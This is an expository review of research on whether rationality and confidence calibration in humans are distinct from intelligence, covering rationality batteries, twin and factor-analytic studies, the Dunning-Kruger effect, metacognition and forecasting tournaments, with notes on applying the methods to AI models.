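Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence, as he explains in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that IQ tests leave out part of thinking. Most critics of the tests complain instead that they ignore empathy, motivation or social skills. Stanovich and West think this complaint concedes too much, because it implies that the tests cover everything about thinking.

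One account divides rationality into two kinds. Instrumental rationality means acting in a way that serves one's goals, and epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence. On this account, overconfidence is one kind of epistemic failure, so calibration is part of rationality.

Their best-known example is a puzzle from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, yet Frederick found that many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. They could have solved the puzzle but weren't inclined to check their first answer. Ren and colleagues draw much the same distinction between an AI model's capabilities and its propensities.

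Stanovich (2012), in *On the distinction between rationality and intelligence*, develops this idea into a "tripartite" model of the mind. The autonomous mind produces fast, automatic responses such as "10 cents". The algorithmic mind can suppress that response and work out a better one, and intelligence tests measure how well it does so. The reflective mind contains a person's goals and thinking habits, which determine whether they stop to check. On this model, someone can have a powerful algorithmic mind but rarely use it to check their automatic responses.

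Reasoning well takes knowledge as well as reflection. Stanovich and West describe a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that never misses it but wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the virus, people most often say 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people the test will flag the one who is infected and about 50 who aren't. A careful person who has never learned to reason about base rates (how common something is to begin with) may get this wrong. Stanovich and West therefore expect rationality to have many components, more than intelligence has, which makes it harder to argue that rationality is a single trait.

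The evidence that rationality is separate from intelligence consists mainly of low correlations between the two. Scores on many tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate only about 0.20 to 0.35 with intelligence, which means they share 4 to 12 per cent of their variance. Myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions, is almost unrelated to intelligence in university samples.

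Framing effects, anchoring and some other classic biases are also largely unrelated to intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one version of a problem. For example, a researcher might describe a treatment to one group by its survival rate and to another by its death rate. The researcher can't score each person's bias this way, and can only check whether the two groups' answers differ less among more intelligent people.

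University students vary less in intelligence than the general public, and scores on single tasks are noisy, both of which lower the correlations between intelligence and rationality. Stanovich and West reply that the correlations leave room for large discrepancies even after correction for both problems. They are right about single tasks, but the result can be very different for a total score over many tasks.

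### The rationality test battery

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), a battery of 20 subtests. It favours breadth over depth, using subtests that are easy to administer instead of the best-known test of each skill, according to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017). A much shorter version, with only probabilistic, statistical and scientific reasoning, correlates 0.79 with the rest of the battery, which is high for a supposedly varied set of skills.

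Much of what the CART measures may be intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites a correlation of 0.695 between CART scores and a brief ability test made up of antonyms, a word checklist and analogies. The two tests therefore share 48 per cent of their variance, far more than the 4 to 12 per cent for single tasks.

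These figures don't contradict each other. If *n* subtests each correlate $r_{tg}$ with intelligence and $r_{tt}$ with one another, their total correlates with intelligence by

$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{n\,r_{tg}}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,r_{tt}}}$$

A long list of biases that each correlate weakly with intelligence is poor evidence that overall rationality is separate from intelligence. If 20 subtests each correlate 0.30 with intelligence and 0.15 with one another, their total correlates 0.68 with intelligence. This is because the quirks and errors of the subtests largely cancel out, while their shared link to intelligence adds up.

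Alternatively, the common part of rationality may consist of a few known traits. Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2021), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found some evidence for a weak rationality factor, but skill with numbers and actively open-minded thinking explained most of it.

### A latent correlation of 0.54

Burgoyne and colleagues studied the question using latent factors, which in principle remove random measurement error. They gave 14 tasks to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. About half had never attended college, so the sample was more varied than most. Ten of the tasks measured intelligence: three tested abstract reasoning, three working memory and four attention control. In one attention task, participants had to look away from a flashing asterisk to catch a letter on the other side of the screen.

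The other four tasks measured rationality. In the Wason selection task, participants saw cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and were given the rule that every card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They had to choose the two cards that could test the rule. The right choice is A and 7, but people tend to pick 4, which can't disprove the rule. The average score was 0.74 out of 10.

The conjunction task described a woman, Linda, in terms that suggested a feminist activist. Participants then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely than the first.

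Two tasks involved base rates. In the stereotype version, participants were told that someone had been drawn at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men. They then read a description of the person that suggested a man, and judged which sex was more likely. In the diagnostic version, they answered medical problems like the one about the virus, and were scored on how far their answers were from the correct ones.

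The diagnostic task ran the wrong way. People who did better on the other tasks gave answers further from the truth, and the size of their errors correlated 0.32 with their scores on Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test. Burgoyne and colleagues left this task out of the factor analysis. The other three gave these results:

| Rationality task | Reliability | Loading on a single rationality factor | Bifactor model: general factor | Bifactor model: rationality factor |
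|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype base rates | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Wason selection | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Diagnostic base rates | 0.44 | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

A loading is the correlation between a task and a factor. The ability tests had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.91, much higher than those of the rationality tasks.

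The rationality factor correlated 0.54 with a general intelligence factor, so the two shared 29 per cent of their variance. When Burgoyne and colleagues fixed the correlation at 1, as it would be if rationality and intelligence were the same thing, the model fit the data much worse (a chi-square difference of 39.68 for a single constraint). They concluded that the two are distinct.

They also fitted a bifactor model, which splits each score into a part due to a general factor, a part due to a narrower factor and an error. For person *i* and rationality task *j*,

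$$x_{ij} = a_j G_i + b_j R_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *G* is the general factor, which affects all 13 tasks, and *R* is a rationality factor that affects only the three rationality tasks and is uncorrelated with *G*. The loadings $b_j$ on *R* were 0.48, 0.73 and 0.27, each larger than the same task's loading on *G*. They would be near zero if rationality were just intelligence.

The bifactor model adds little evidence beyond the original model. If two factors correlate 0.54, the part of one that is independent of the other has a relative size of $\sqrt{1-0.54^2} = 0.84$. Multiplying the original loadings by 0.84 gives 0.48, 0.72 and 0.28, almost exactly the bifactor loadings. The two models also fit the data almost equally well, with chi-square values of 147.0 and 146.5.

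### How much the dropped task matters

Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnostic task could be evidence against a common rationality, since people who were more rational on three tasks were less rational on the fourth. They suspect that the questions were confusing, because some left out the rate of false positives. The scoring may also have contributed. In one problem the right answer is 67 per cent and the tempting answer is 99.5 per cent, so a participant who guessed 50 per cent would score better than one who used the test's accuracy but forgot the base rate. But other ways of scoring gave the same pattern, and Stanovich and West had found a similar one in 1998.

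The exclusion does more to weaken the claim that rationality is one trait than the claim that it differs from intelligence. Dropping the one task whose results disagreed with the rest leaves tasks that agree, whether or not rationality is a single trait.

A factor built on three tasks is also very hard to refute. The three tasks have three correlations (0.49, 0.29 and 0.19), and a one-factor model has three loadings to fit them. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces the correlations almost exactly (0.57 × 0.86 = 0.49, for example). Nearly any three positive correlations would have fitted as well. A fourth task would have given six correlations but only four loadings, so the model could have failed to fit them.

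The "rationality factor" is also narrower than its name suggests, and in practice it is close to being the conjunction task. It accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in that task, whose estimated reliability is only 0.69. Taken literally, these figures mean the factor explains more than all the variance that isn't noise, although such reliability estimates tend to be a little low. The task with the next-highest loading, on stereotypes and base rates, uses the same format, in which people read a vivid description and then choose which of two statements is more likely. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that this shared method may have strengthened the factor.

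The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that the ability to resist a misleading stereotype when judging probabilities is related to intelligence but isn't the same thing. Low reliability can't explain the difference, since the factor analysis already allows for random error, though it does make the 0.54 estimate less precise.

Another part of the study shows that removing a single task can change whether two abilities appear distinct. Attention control and abstract reasoning initially had a latent correlation of 0.93, statistically indistinguishable from 1. To separate them, Burgoyne and colleagues removed the attention task that correlated most with the reasoning tests. The correlation fell to 0.83, which was significantly different from 1 (*p* = 0.04) by the same test they had used for rationality.

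### Two studies that found one trait

Other researchers have used a different battery, the Adult Decision-Making Competence test. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* lists its six parts: resistance to framing, applying decision rules, under- or overconfidence, consistency in judging risks, resistance to sunk costs, and recognizing social norms. In *General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence*, Blacksmith, Behrend and colleagues (2019) concluded that scores on this test are largely indistinguishable from general mental ability. In the terms used earlier for calibration, they consider decision-making competence separate by definition but not statistically, and they recommend treating it as an acquired skill instead of an underlying trait.

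Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh reached a similar conclusion from a Brisbane twin study of 1,570 people. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern completion (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*). Bates compared three statistical models, in which rationality is entirely separate from intelligence, overlaps with it but adds something, or falls entirely under it (RiotIQ, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*). The third model fitted best, and Bates called the reflection test "a great little IQ test".

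The reflection test had a loading of 0.70 on the general factor, according to *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, a forum discussion of the paper's path diagram. The general factor therefore leaves 51 per cent of the test's variance unexplained. With only one rationality test, an ordinary factor analysis can't show whether the rest is measurement error, something specific to that test or a real disposition that other rationality tests would share.

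Twin data can show that the remainder isn't just noise, if identical twins resemble each other in it more than fraternal twins do. According to the forum discussion, the diagram shows some genetic influence on the test beyond the general factor. But even a heritable remainder might be specific to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem.

### Decision acuity

In *Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity* (2021), Moutoussis, Garzón and colleagues looked for what a wide range of decision tasks had in common, rather than starting with a list of known biases. They had 830 people aged 14 to 24 do seven tasks involving gambling, learning from rewards, planning, gathering information and trusting a partner with money. From the results they extracted 32 measures, such as how fast a person learned and how erratically they chose.

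Only one of the four factors they found, which they named "decision acuity", drew on several tasks. People with high acuity learned quickly, chose consistently and gave more weight to distant rewards. But acuity explained little of the variation in most of the measures, since the four factors left over 80 per cent of the variance unexplained in 22 of the 32. Similarly, *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg?* reports that most studies find weak or no correlations between tasks that supposedly measure decision-making ability.

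But the factor was fairly stable. Among the 571 people who repeated the tasks about 18 months later, scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.68, compared with 0.77 for IQ. Participants with higher acuity also reported better social functioning, even after Moutoussis and colleagues controlled for IQ and age. This is stronger evidence for a separate trait than another correlation between laboratory tasks would be, because the social functioning questionnaires had a different format from the tasks.

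The evidence from brain scans is weaker. Connectivity between brain regions predicted decision acuity with a correlation of 0.145, explaining about 2 per cent of the variance. After adjustment for IQ, the correlation for all connections together fell to 0.02, although three of the 14 regional networks still predicted acuity.

Moutoussis and colleagues call decision acuity distinct from IQ because their index of overlap was 0.76, below a customary limit of 0.85. The index appears to be the correlation between decision acuity and IQ, corrected for measurement error. If so, the two share 58 per cent of their reliable variance, twice as much as rationality and intelligence shared in the Atlanta study.

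### Predicting how life turns out

A trait that overlaps heavily with intelligence may still be worth measuring if it improves predictions. Parker and Fischhoff (2005) gave seven decision tasks to adolescents in a long-running study. Burgoyne and colleagues note that low scores predicted juvenile delinquency. Adding the scores to measures of cognitive ability also improved predictions of risky behaviour.

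Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff extended the work to adults in 2007 with the six-part competence test. They asked participants about bad outcomes that poor decisions can cause, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015, *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*). Competence correlated 0.61 with Raven's matrices and 0.50 with reading comprehension. It still predicted these outcomes after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. A later review by the test's developers, *Decision-making competence*, suggests that the scores may also reflect motivation, emotion regulation and experience.

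The most practical evidence that rationality is separate from intelligence is that a rationality test improves predictions already based on IQ, but measurement noise can produce the same result. Suppose intelligence is the only trait that affects some outcome, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A researcher measures intelligence with an IQ test that has a reliability of 0.8, and adds a "rationality test" that is really a second IQ test with a reliability of 0.5. A regression on both gives the IQ test a standardized weight of 0.37 and the rationality test a weight of 0.12. The second test improves the prediction only because the first measures intelligence imperfectly. In a sample of a thousand people, the second test's weight would be clearly different from zero, and the researcher might mistakenly conclude that it measures a separate trait.

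### Correcting for noise in the older test

Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test was only a maths test. They tested this claim with Frederick, Daniel Kahneman and Andrew Meyer in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by researchers who disagree. They gave 4,407 people eight reflection questions with tempting wrong answers and eight maths questions of similar difficulty without such answers (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*).

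The two tests correlated 0.75, or 0.88 after correction for unreliability. A model with two factors nevertheless fitted better than a model with one. When Meyer and colleagues used both tests to predict other scores, the standardized weights were:

| Outcome | Maths test | Reflection test | Reflection test after correcting only the maths test for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic numeracy | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
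| Accepting evolution; rejecting religion, the paranormal and pseudo-profound statements | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Choices about delay and risk | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Trick questions without maths | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The last column, which matters most, estimates what the reflection test would add to a perfectly reliable maths test. This standard is deliberately harsh because the reflection test keeps all its own noise. Most of the reflection test's contribution to predicting numeracy disappears, as it should if that contribution came from noise in the maths test. Its contributions to predicting the other outcomes barely change.

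Meyer and colleagues then told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average reflection score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. If the test measures the habit of checking one's first answer, the revised scores should depend more on maths ability, because participants no longer had to notice their own mistakes. The revised scores did predict maths and numeracy better than the original scores, but they were much worse at predicting answers to the non-mathematical trick questions.

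This is about the best evidence available on people. It shows that the reflection test measures something besides mathematical aptitude, but that something could still be other parts of general intelligence, which Bates measured more broadly.

### Why the studies disagree

The verdicts don't follow the size of the overlap:

| Study | Rationality measure | Ability measure | Correlation | Shared variance | Verdict |
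|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgoyne and colleagues | Three reasoning tasks | Reasoning, memory and attention | 0.54 | 29% | Distinct |
| Bates | Cognitive Reflection Test | Vocabulary, numbers and patterns | 0.70 | 49% | Same |
| Moutoussis and colleagues | 32 measures from seven tasks | IQ | 0.76 | 58% | Distinct |
| Meyer and colleagues | Eight reflection questions | Eight maths questions | 0.88 | 77% | Distinct |

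The figure for Bates would be higher if it allowed for noise in the reflection test. Even so, the study with the largest overlap found two traits, partly because the researchers tested different things. Burgoyne and colleagues tested whether the correlation was exactly 1, which a large sample will rule out even when the correlation is 0.88. Moutoussis and colleagues tested whether it was below 0.85, and Bates tested whether a separate factor improved the fit. A study of AI models should report how much reliable variance in calibration is left after accounting for capability, with a margin of error, because calling the two traits "distinct" doesn't show how much they differ.

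The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The reflection test loads 0.70 on general ability, the Wason task 0.20, and myside bias close to zero. Researchers can therefore get almost any answer by choosing which tasks count as rationality. Calibration has the same problem, since the Brier score and RMS calibration error can rank the same models very differently. The best protection is to choose the scores before seeing the results and to report all of them, including those that go against the hypothesis. A calibration factor also needs at least four measures in different formats for the data to have a fair chance of refuting it.

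Differences in reliability account for some of the apparent conflict between Stanovich and West's figures and the later ones. In the Atlanta data, the stereotype task correlated 0.33 with Raven's matrices, within their range of 0.20 to 0.35. The two tests had reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.81. Dividing by the square root of their product gives

$$\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{0.46 \times 0.81}} = 0.54$$

So the same relationship can produce a raw correlation that suggests near-independence and a latent correlation that Burgoyne and colleagues call strong. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes two small experiments in which scores on a rationality battery correlated 0.70 with a retest, so better reliability is possible. Studies of AI models should report the reliability of their calibration scores. When researchers test whether calibration adds to predictions based on capability, they should follow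 Meyer and colleagues and correct the capability score for noise but leave the calibration score uncorrected.

A narrow measure of ability also leaves more variation for another test to explain. The ten ability tasks in Atlanta included no test of vocabulary or general knowledge. Problems about probability depend partly on what people have learned, so some of what remained in the rationality factor may have reflected education. The 2007 study of life outcomes has a similar weakness if fluid intelligence was its only control. In AI research, a calibration score might seem to measure something separate from capability only because it reflects factual knowledge that a mathematics benchmark misses. The capability measure should cover mathematics and factual knowledge, and preferably coding and reading comprehension.

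Researchers usually attribute differences in rationality that intelligence doesn't explain to thinking dispositions, but the direct evidence for this is thin. In a 2008 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a composite measure of thinking dispositions explained only 3 per cent of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. The second-chance method is more convincing because it changes how much a task requires a disposition and then measures the effect. An AI researcher could use a similar method by telling a model which of its answers were wrong, letting it try again, and comparing how well its first and second scores predict calibration on other tests.

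### Where the comparison with people breaks down

All these studies treat their participants as independent samples from one species, except for the twins, whose relatedness Bates accounted for in the analysis. AI models often share training data, and many are modified copies of one another, so 300 models may provide far less evidence than 300 people.

A disposition in a person is also different from one in an AI model. Decision acuity was fairly stable in people over 18 months, and nobody had designed it. A developer can change how readily an AI model expresses doubt within a day, and a user can do so with one sentence of instructions. If equally capable models differ in calibration, the cause may be a company's decision about tone. Such a difference would be real and might matter a great deal to users, but it could disappear with the next update.

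Some classic tests are nearly useless for AI models. The bat-and-ball puzzle appears all over the internet, so a model may give the right answer from memory without reflection. Even rewording the puzzle may not help much if the model recognizes the type.

Framing bias is easier to measure in an individual AI model than in an individual person. A person who has seen a problem framed in terms of survival will remember it when shown the version about deaths, so psychologists often need a separate group for each version. A researcher can give both versions to the same AI model in separate conversations, hundreds of times if necessary, and calculate a bias score for that model.

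## Confidence calibration in people

Calibration makes up only a small part of most rationality tests, but psychologists have studied it in its own right since the 1970s. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked, "Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?" They found that people who knew more were also more confident, but that people in general were rather insensitive to how much they knew.

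Whether calibration in people is a trait separate from intelligence depends on the measure used. Mean confidence, overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) and confidence discrimination differ a good deal in how stable they are and in how closely they correlate with intelligence.

### A confidence factor

In *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) tested 520 US Air Force recruits on vocabulary, general knowledge, abstract reasoning and visualization. Each area had a multiple-choice test and an open-ended one, and the recruits rated their confidence in every answer as a percentage. They were overconfident on all eight tests, by 24 points on multiple-choice general knowledge but only 5 points on recognizing words with parts of the lettering missing.

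Recruits who were confident on one test tended to be confident on the others, with correlations in mean confidence of 0.21 to 0.72 between every pair of tests. Lazar Stankov, one of the researchers, had found a common "confidence factor" in earlier studies, and the group fitted a model with such a factor alongside factors for the abilities. All eight confidence scores loaded on the confidence factor, at 0.38 to 0.74, and the model fitted well after several modifications. With eight scores, the researchers could have found evidence against a common factor, which was hardly possible for the rationality factor in the Atlanta study because it had only three tasks.

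The confidence scores also loaded on the ability factors, because people who knew more were more confident. So the confidence factor captures only the confidence that ability doesn't explain. It correlated between −0.07 and −0.39 with the five ability factors, so more able recruits had slightly less of this unexplained confidence. A second experiment, with 107 people, added perceptual tests and personality questionnaires. The confidence factor appeared again and was only weakly related to personality.

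### Overconfidence and ability

Pallier and colleagues compared accuracy in one question format with overconfidence in the other, so that lucky guesses would not link the two measures. On the multiple-choice tests alone, accuracy and overconfidence correlated −0.46. The correlation weakened to −0.13 when multiple-choice accuracy was paired with overconfidence on the open-ended tests. Open-ended accuracy correlated −0.23 with overconfidence in either format, perhaps because guesses are rarely correct when there are no options to choose from.

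| Measure | Correlation with the same measure in the other format | Correlation with accuracy in the other format |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.76 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Overconfidence | 0.66 | −0.13 and −0.23 |

The first column of figures can serve as an estimate of reliability. Taking the average of −0.13 and −0.23 and correcting it for measurement error gives

$$\frac{-0.18}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.66}} \approx -0.26$$

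Overconfidence and ability therefore share about 7 per cent of their reliable variance, and mean confidence and ability share about 33 per cent. By this measure, overconfidence is much less closely related to intelligence than any of the rationality measures compared in the previous section, which shared 29 to 77 per cent.

Overconfidence is stable mostly because mean confidence is stable. A recruit's mean confidence in one format correlated 0.35 or 0.55 with overconfidence in the other, much more strongly than accuracy did. People seem to have a habitual level of confidence that carries over from test to test and only partly adjusts to how well they are doing.

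Both formats covered the same subjects, so these figures show stability across formats more than across kinds of task. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* compares a perception task with a memory task. The researchers adjusted the difficulty of both until more than 300 participants were getting about 71 or 72 per cent right on each. Confidence still correlated closely between the two tasks. Because everyone had nearly the same accuracy, any difference in mean confidence between two people must have been about equal to the difference in their overconfidence.

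Overconfidence is also easier to measure reliably than calibration in the narrower sense. Stankov and Crawford (1996), in *Confidence judgments in studies of individual differences*, found that overconfidence scores were more reliable than scores for calibration, resolution, and the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers. Among the Air Force recruits, the reliability of overconfidence within a test was 0.56 to 0.67, about the same as for accuracy, while the reliability of mean confidence was 0.83 to 0.90.

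### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A correlation of about −0.2 seems hard to reconcile with the most famous finding about self-assessment. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave people a test of logical reasoning. Those in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th, while those in the top quarter slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that recognizing bad reasoning takes the same skill as reasoning well, so poor reasoners can't see their own mistakes.

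Much simpler assumptions produce the same pattern. Self-estimates of intelligence correlate only about 0.33 with measured intelligence, according to a meta-analysis of 41 studies cited in Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, and most people rate themselves above average. Suppose people's guesses at their own IQ follow the line

$$\text{average guess} = 110 + 0.33\,(\text{IQ} - 100)$$

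with the same amount of scatter at every level. People with an IQ of 85 will guess 105 on average, which is 20 points too high. People with an IQ of 115 will be about right, and those with an IQ of 130 will guess 10 points too low. The least intelligent overestimate themselves the most, although one formula describes everyone and nobody's guesses are any noisier than anyone else's. The limits of the scale can add to the effect, since someone at the very bottom can only guess too high. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, build such limits into their model.

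Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs of poor insight that this arithmetic can't produce. If less able people judge themselves less well, their guesses should be more scattered around the line, and the line should get steeper as ability rises. Among 929 people tested on Raven's matrices, the size of the deviations from the line correlated only −0.05 with intelligence, and the line was essentially straight.

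Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how the two researchers converted people's ratings of their own intelligence into IQs. Participants placed themselves in one of 25 boxes, from low to high intelligence, and the researchers assigned the boxes IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. Someone who ticks that box probably means they are at about the 80th percentile, an IQ of 112. The conversion would then exaggerate the errors of able people and hide those of less able people, which could cancel out a real effect.

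This is a good objection, but it largely doesn't apply to Hofer and colleagues' study. They showed 281 participants a graph of the IQ distribution and asked them to place themselves directly on the IQ scale. The traditional analysis found a Dunning-Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence, while the newer tests gave some support for the effect only in verbal intelligence. The participants were mostly university students, so the study provides little evidence about people of low ability.

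Critics also say the original method double-dips by using one test both to rank people and to calculate their errors. Bad luck on the test then both lowers a person's rank and inflates their overestimate. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) separated the two measurements by giving 151 students and graduates 48 puzzles to measure skill and 90 different ones to measure self-assessment. Skill still correlated −0.57 with error in people's estimates of their rank and −0.43 with error in their estimates of their score, so double-dipping doesn't fully explain the pattern. But further analysis attributed the pattern overwhelmingly to differences in performance, and hardly at all to insight.

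The Dunning-Kruger effect has turned up among medical residents, chess players, gun owners and many other groups, according to a defence of it in The Psychologist. That range doesn't strengthen the defence much, because the statistical explanation predicts the same pattern wherever self-estimates are noisy and a bit too high. The effect is still accurate as a description, since a poor performer's self-estimate is likely to be too high. There is less support for the popular image of incompetent people as very confident. When McIntosh and colleagues asked for confidence after each puzzle, the poor performers were *less* confident than the good ones (a correlation of 0.30 between performance and mean confidence).

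### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The same puzzles provide a fairly direct answer to Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's question. Confidence discrimination, measured as meta-*d′*, correlated 0.66 with performance on these puzzles and 0.50 with skill on the separate set. Metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′*, correlated −0.13 with performance, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who are better at the puzzles know more about which of their answers are right, but only because they have better evidence, which they use no better than other people do.

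Expertise doesn't guarantee that people's confidence will discriminate well between their correct and wrong answers either. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) studied climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than non-experts and more confident in their correct answers. But they were also at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and their discrimination was similarly low.

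*Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* found that over 99 per cent of the variance in metacognitive efficiency was unrelated to Raven's matrices and other cognitive tests. This suggests that efficiency may be a trait separate from intelligence, but random numbers would also be unrelated to those tests. To count as a trait, efficiency must also be consistent across different kinds of task.

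In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues tested 181 people on memory for word pairs, general knowledge, visual perception and executive function (here, holding and manipulating letters and numbers in mind). Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 for mean confidence. For efficiency, simple correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, and only two of the six were significant. A hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's efficiency together and allows for the noise in each score, gave higher correlations of 0.28 to 0.69.

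Each task had only 40 questions, so noise could account for the gap. In the datasets that Rahnev analysed, the two halves of a test correlated only about 0.42 on average when researchers calculated metacognition scores from 50 trials. If the reliability here was similar, each simple correlation should be about 0.42 times the true one:

| Pair of tasks | Hierarchical estimate | Simple correlation expected from noise | Simple correlation found |
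|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and perception | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Word pairs and executive function | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Perception and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Perception and executive function | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| General knowledge and executive function | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The match is good enough to suggest that the relationship isn't an artifact of the model, but the model's estimates are very imprecise. The interval for perception and general knowledge ran from 0.36 to 0.94, and the one for word pairs and perception included zero.

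*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered study of metacognition in perception, memory and two kinds of trivia. After controlling for cognitive ability, metacognition in different domains shared up to 15 to 20 per cent of its variance, equivalent to correlations of about 0.39 to 0.45. The lowest correlation was between the two trivia tests, on nutrition and global economics, even though they had the same format and difficulty. Task format can also matter. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) traces earlier contradictory results to studies that mixed two-choice questions with yes-or-no ones. People probably have some general skill at judging their own answers, but it is modest, and nobody can yet say when it carries over from one domain to another.

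The efficiency score also has problems, because it falls slightly as a task gets easier and rises when people report higher confidence. People's mean confidence is consistent across tasks, so it may make their efficiency look slightly more consistent than it is.

Adding trials to each session would not fix the measure's low reliability from one day to the next, because the two halves of a 400-trial test already correlated above 0.96 in Rahnev's analysis. Mean confidence, by contrast, correlated above 0.86 between days even with only 50 trials.

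### Forecasting tournaments and calibration training

Forecasting tournaments test whether this matters for real-world judgements. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to forecast events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The groups competed for the best Brier score, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and tried to find out why some forecast better than others.

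Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 events. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy. So did training in probability, working in a team, spending longer on a question and updating forecasts more often. The best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that required deliberate practice and constant attention to the news.

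These results don't show that intelligent people are better calibrated. The Brier score rewards resolution as well as calibration, and knowing more about politics should mainly help with resolution. It is also unclear how much effort helps, because people who updated their forecasts often may already have been better informed or more motivated. The participants were also more intelligent than the general population, which would tend to weaken the correlation between intelligence and accuracy.

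The effect of training is easier to interpret because the project assigned training at random. In 2014 Mellers et al. reported that training and teamwork improved both calibration and resolution. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with an untrained group. Cognitive ability and practice contributed largely independently.

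An hour of instruction is very unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, so calibration in people seems separate from intelligence in the sense that training can change it without changing intelligence. It is less clear that training can change calibration without changing skill at the task. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people on an unfamiliar task, both accuracy and calibration improved. In the tournament, better resolution likewise means that the forecasts had become more informative.

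Regular feedback may work better than a single lesson. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, are particularly well calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* suggests that how often people get feedback, and what kind, affects their overconfidence.

### Which part of calibration is most like a trait

The figures below come from different groups of people and different tasks, so only the large contrasts mean much.

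| Component | Consistency across tasks | Reliability | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.76 across formats; 0.19 to 0.39 across unlike tasks | 0.83 to 0.90 within a test; above 0.86 across days | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Overconfidence | 0.66 across formats | 0.56 to 0.67 within a test | −0.13 to −0.23 |
| Confidence discrimination | Hard to interpret, because it follows performance | At most 0.75 across days | 0.50 to 0.66 with skill at the same task |
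| Metacognitive efficiency | 0.28 to 0.69 after allowing for noise | 0.16 to 0.42 across days | About −0.13 |

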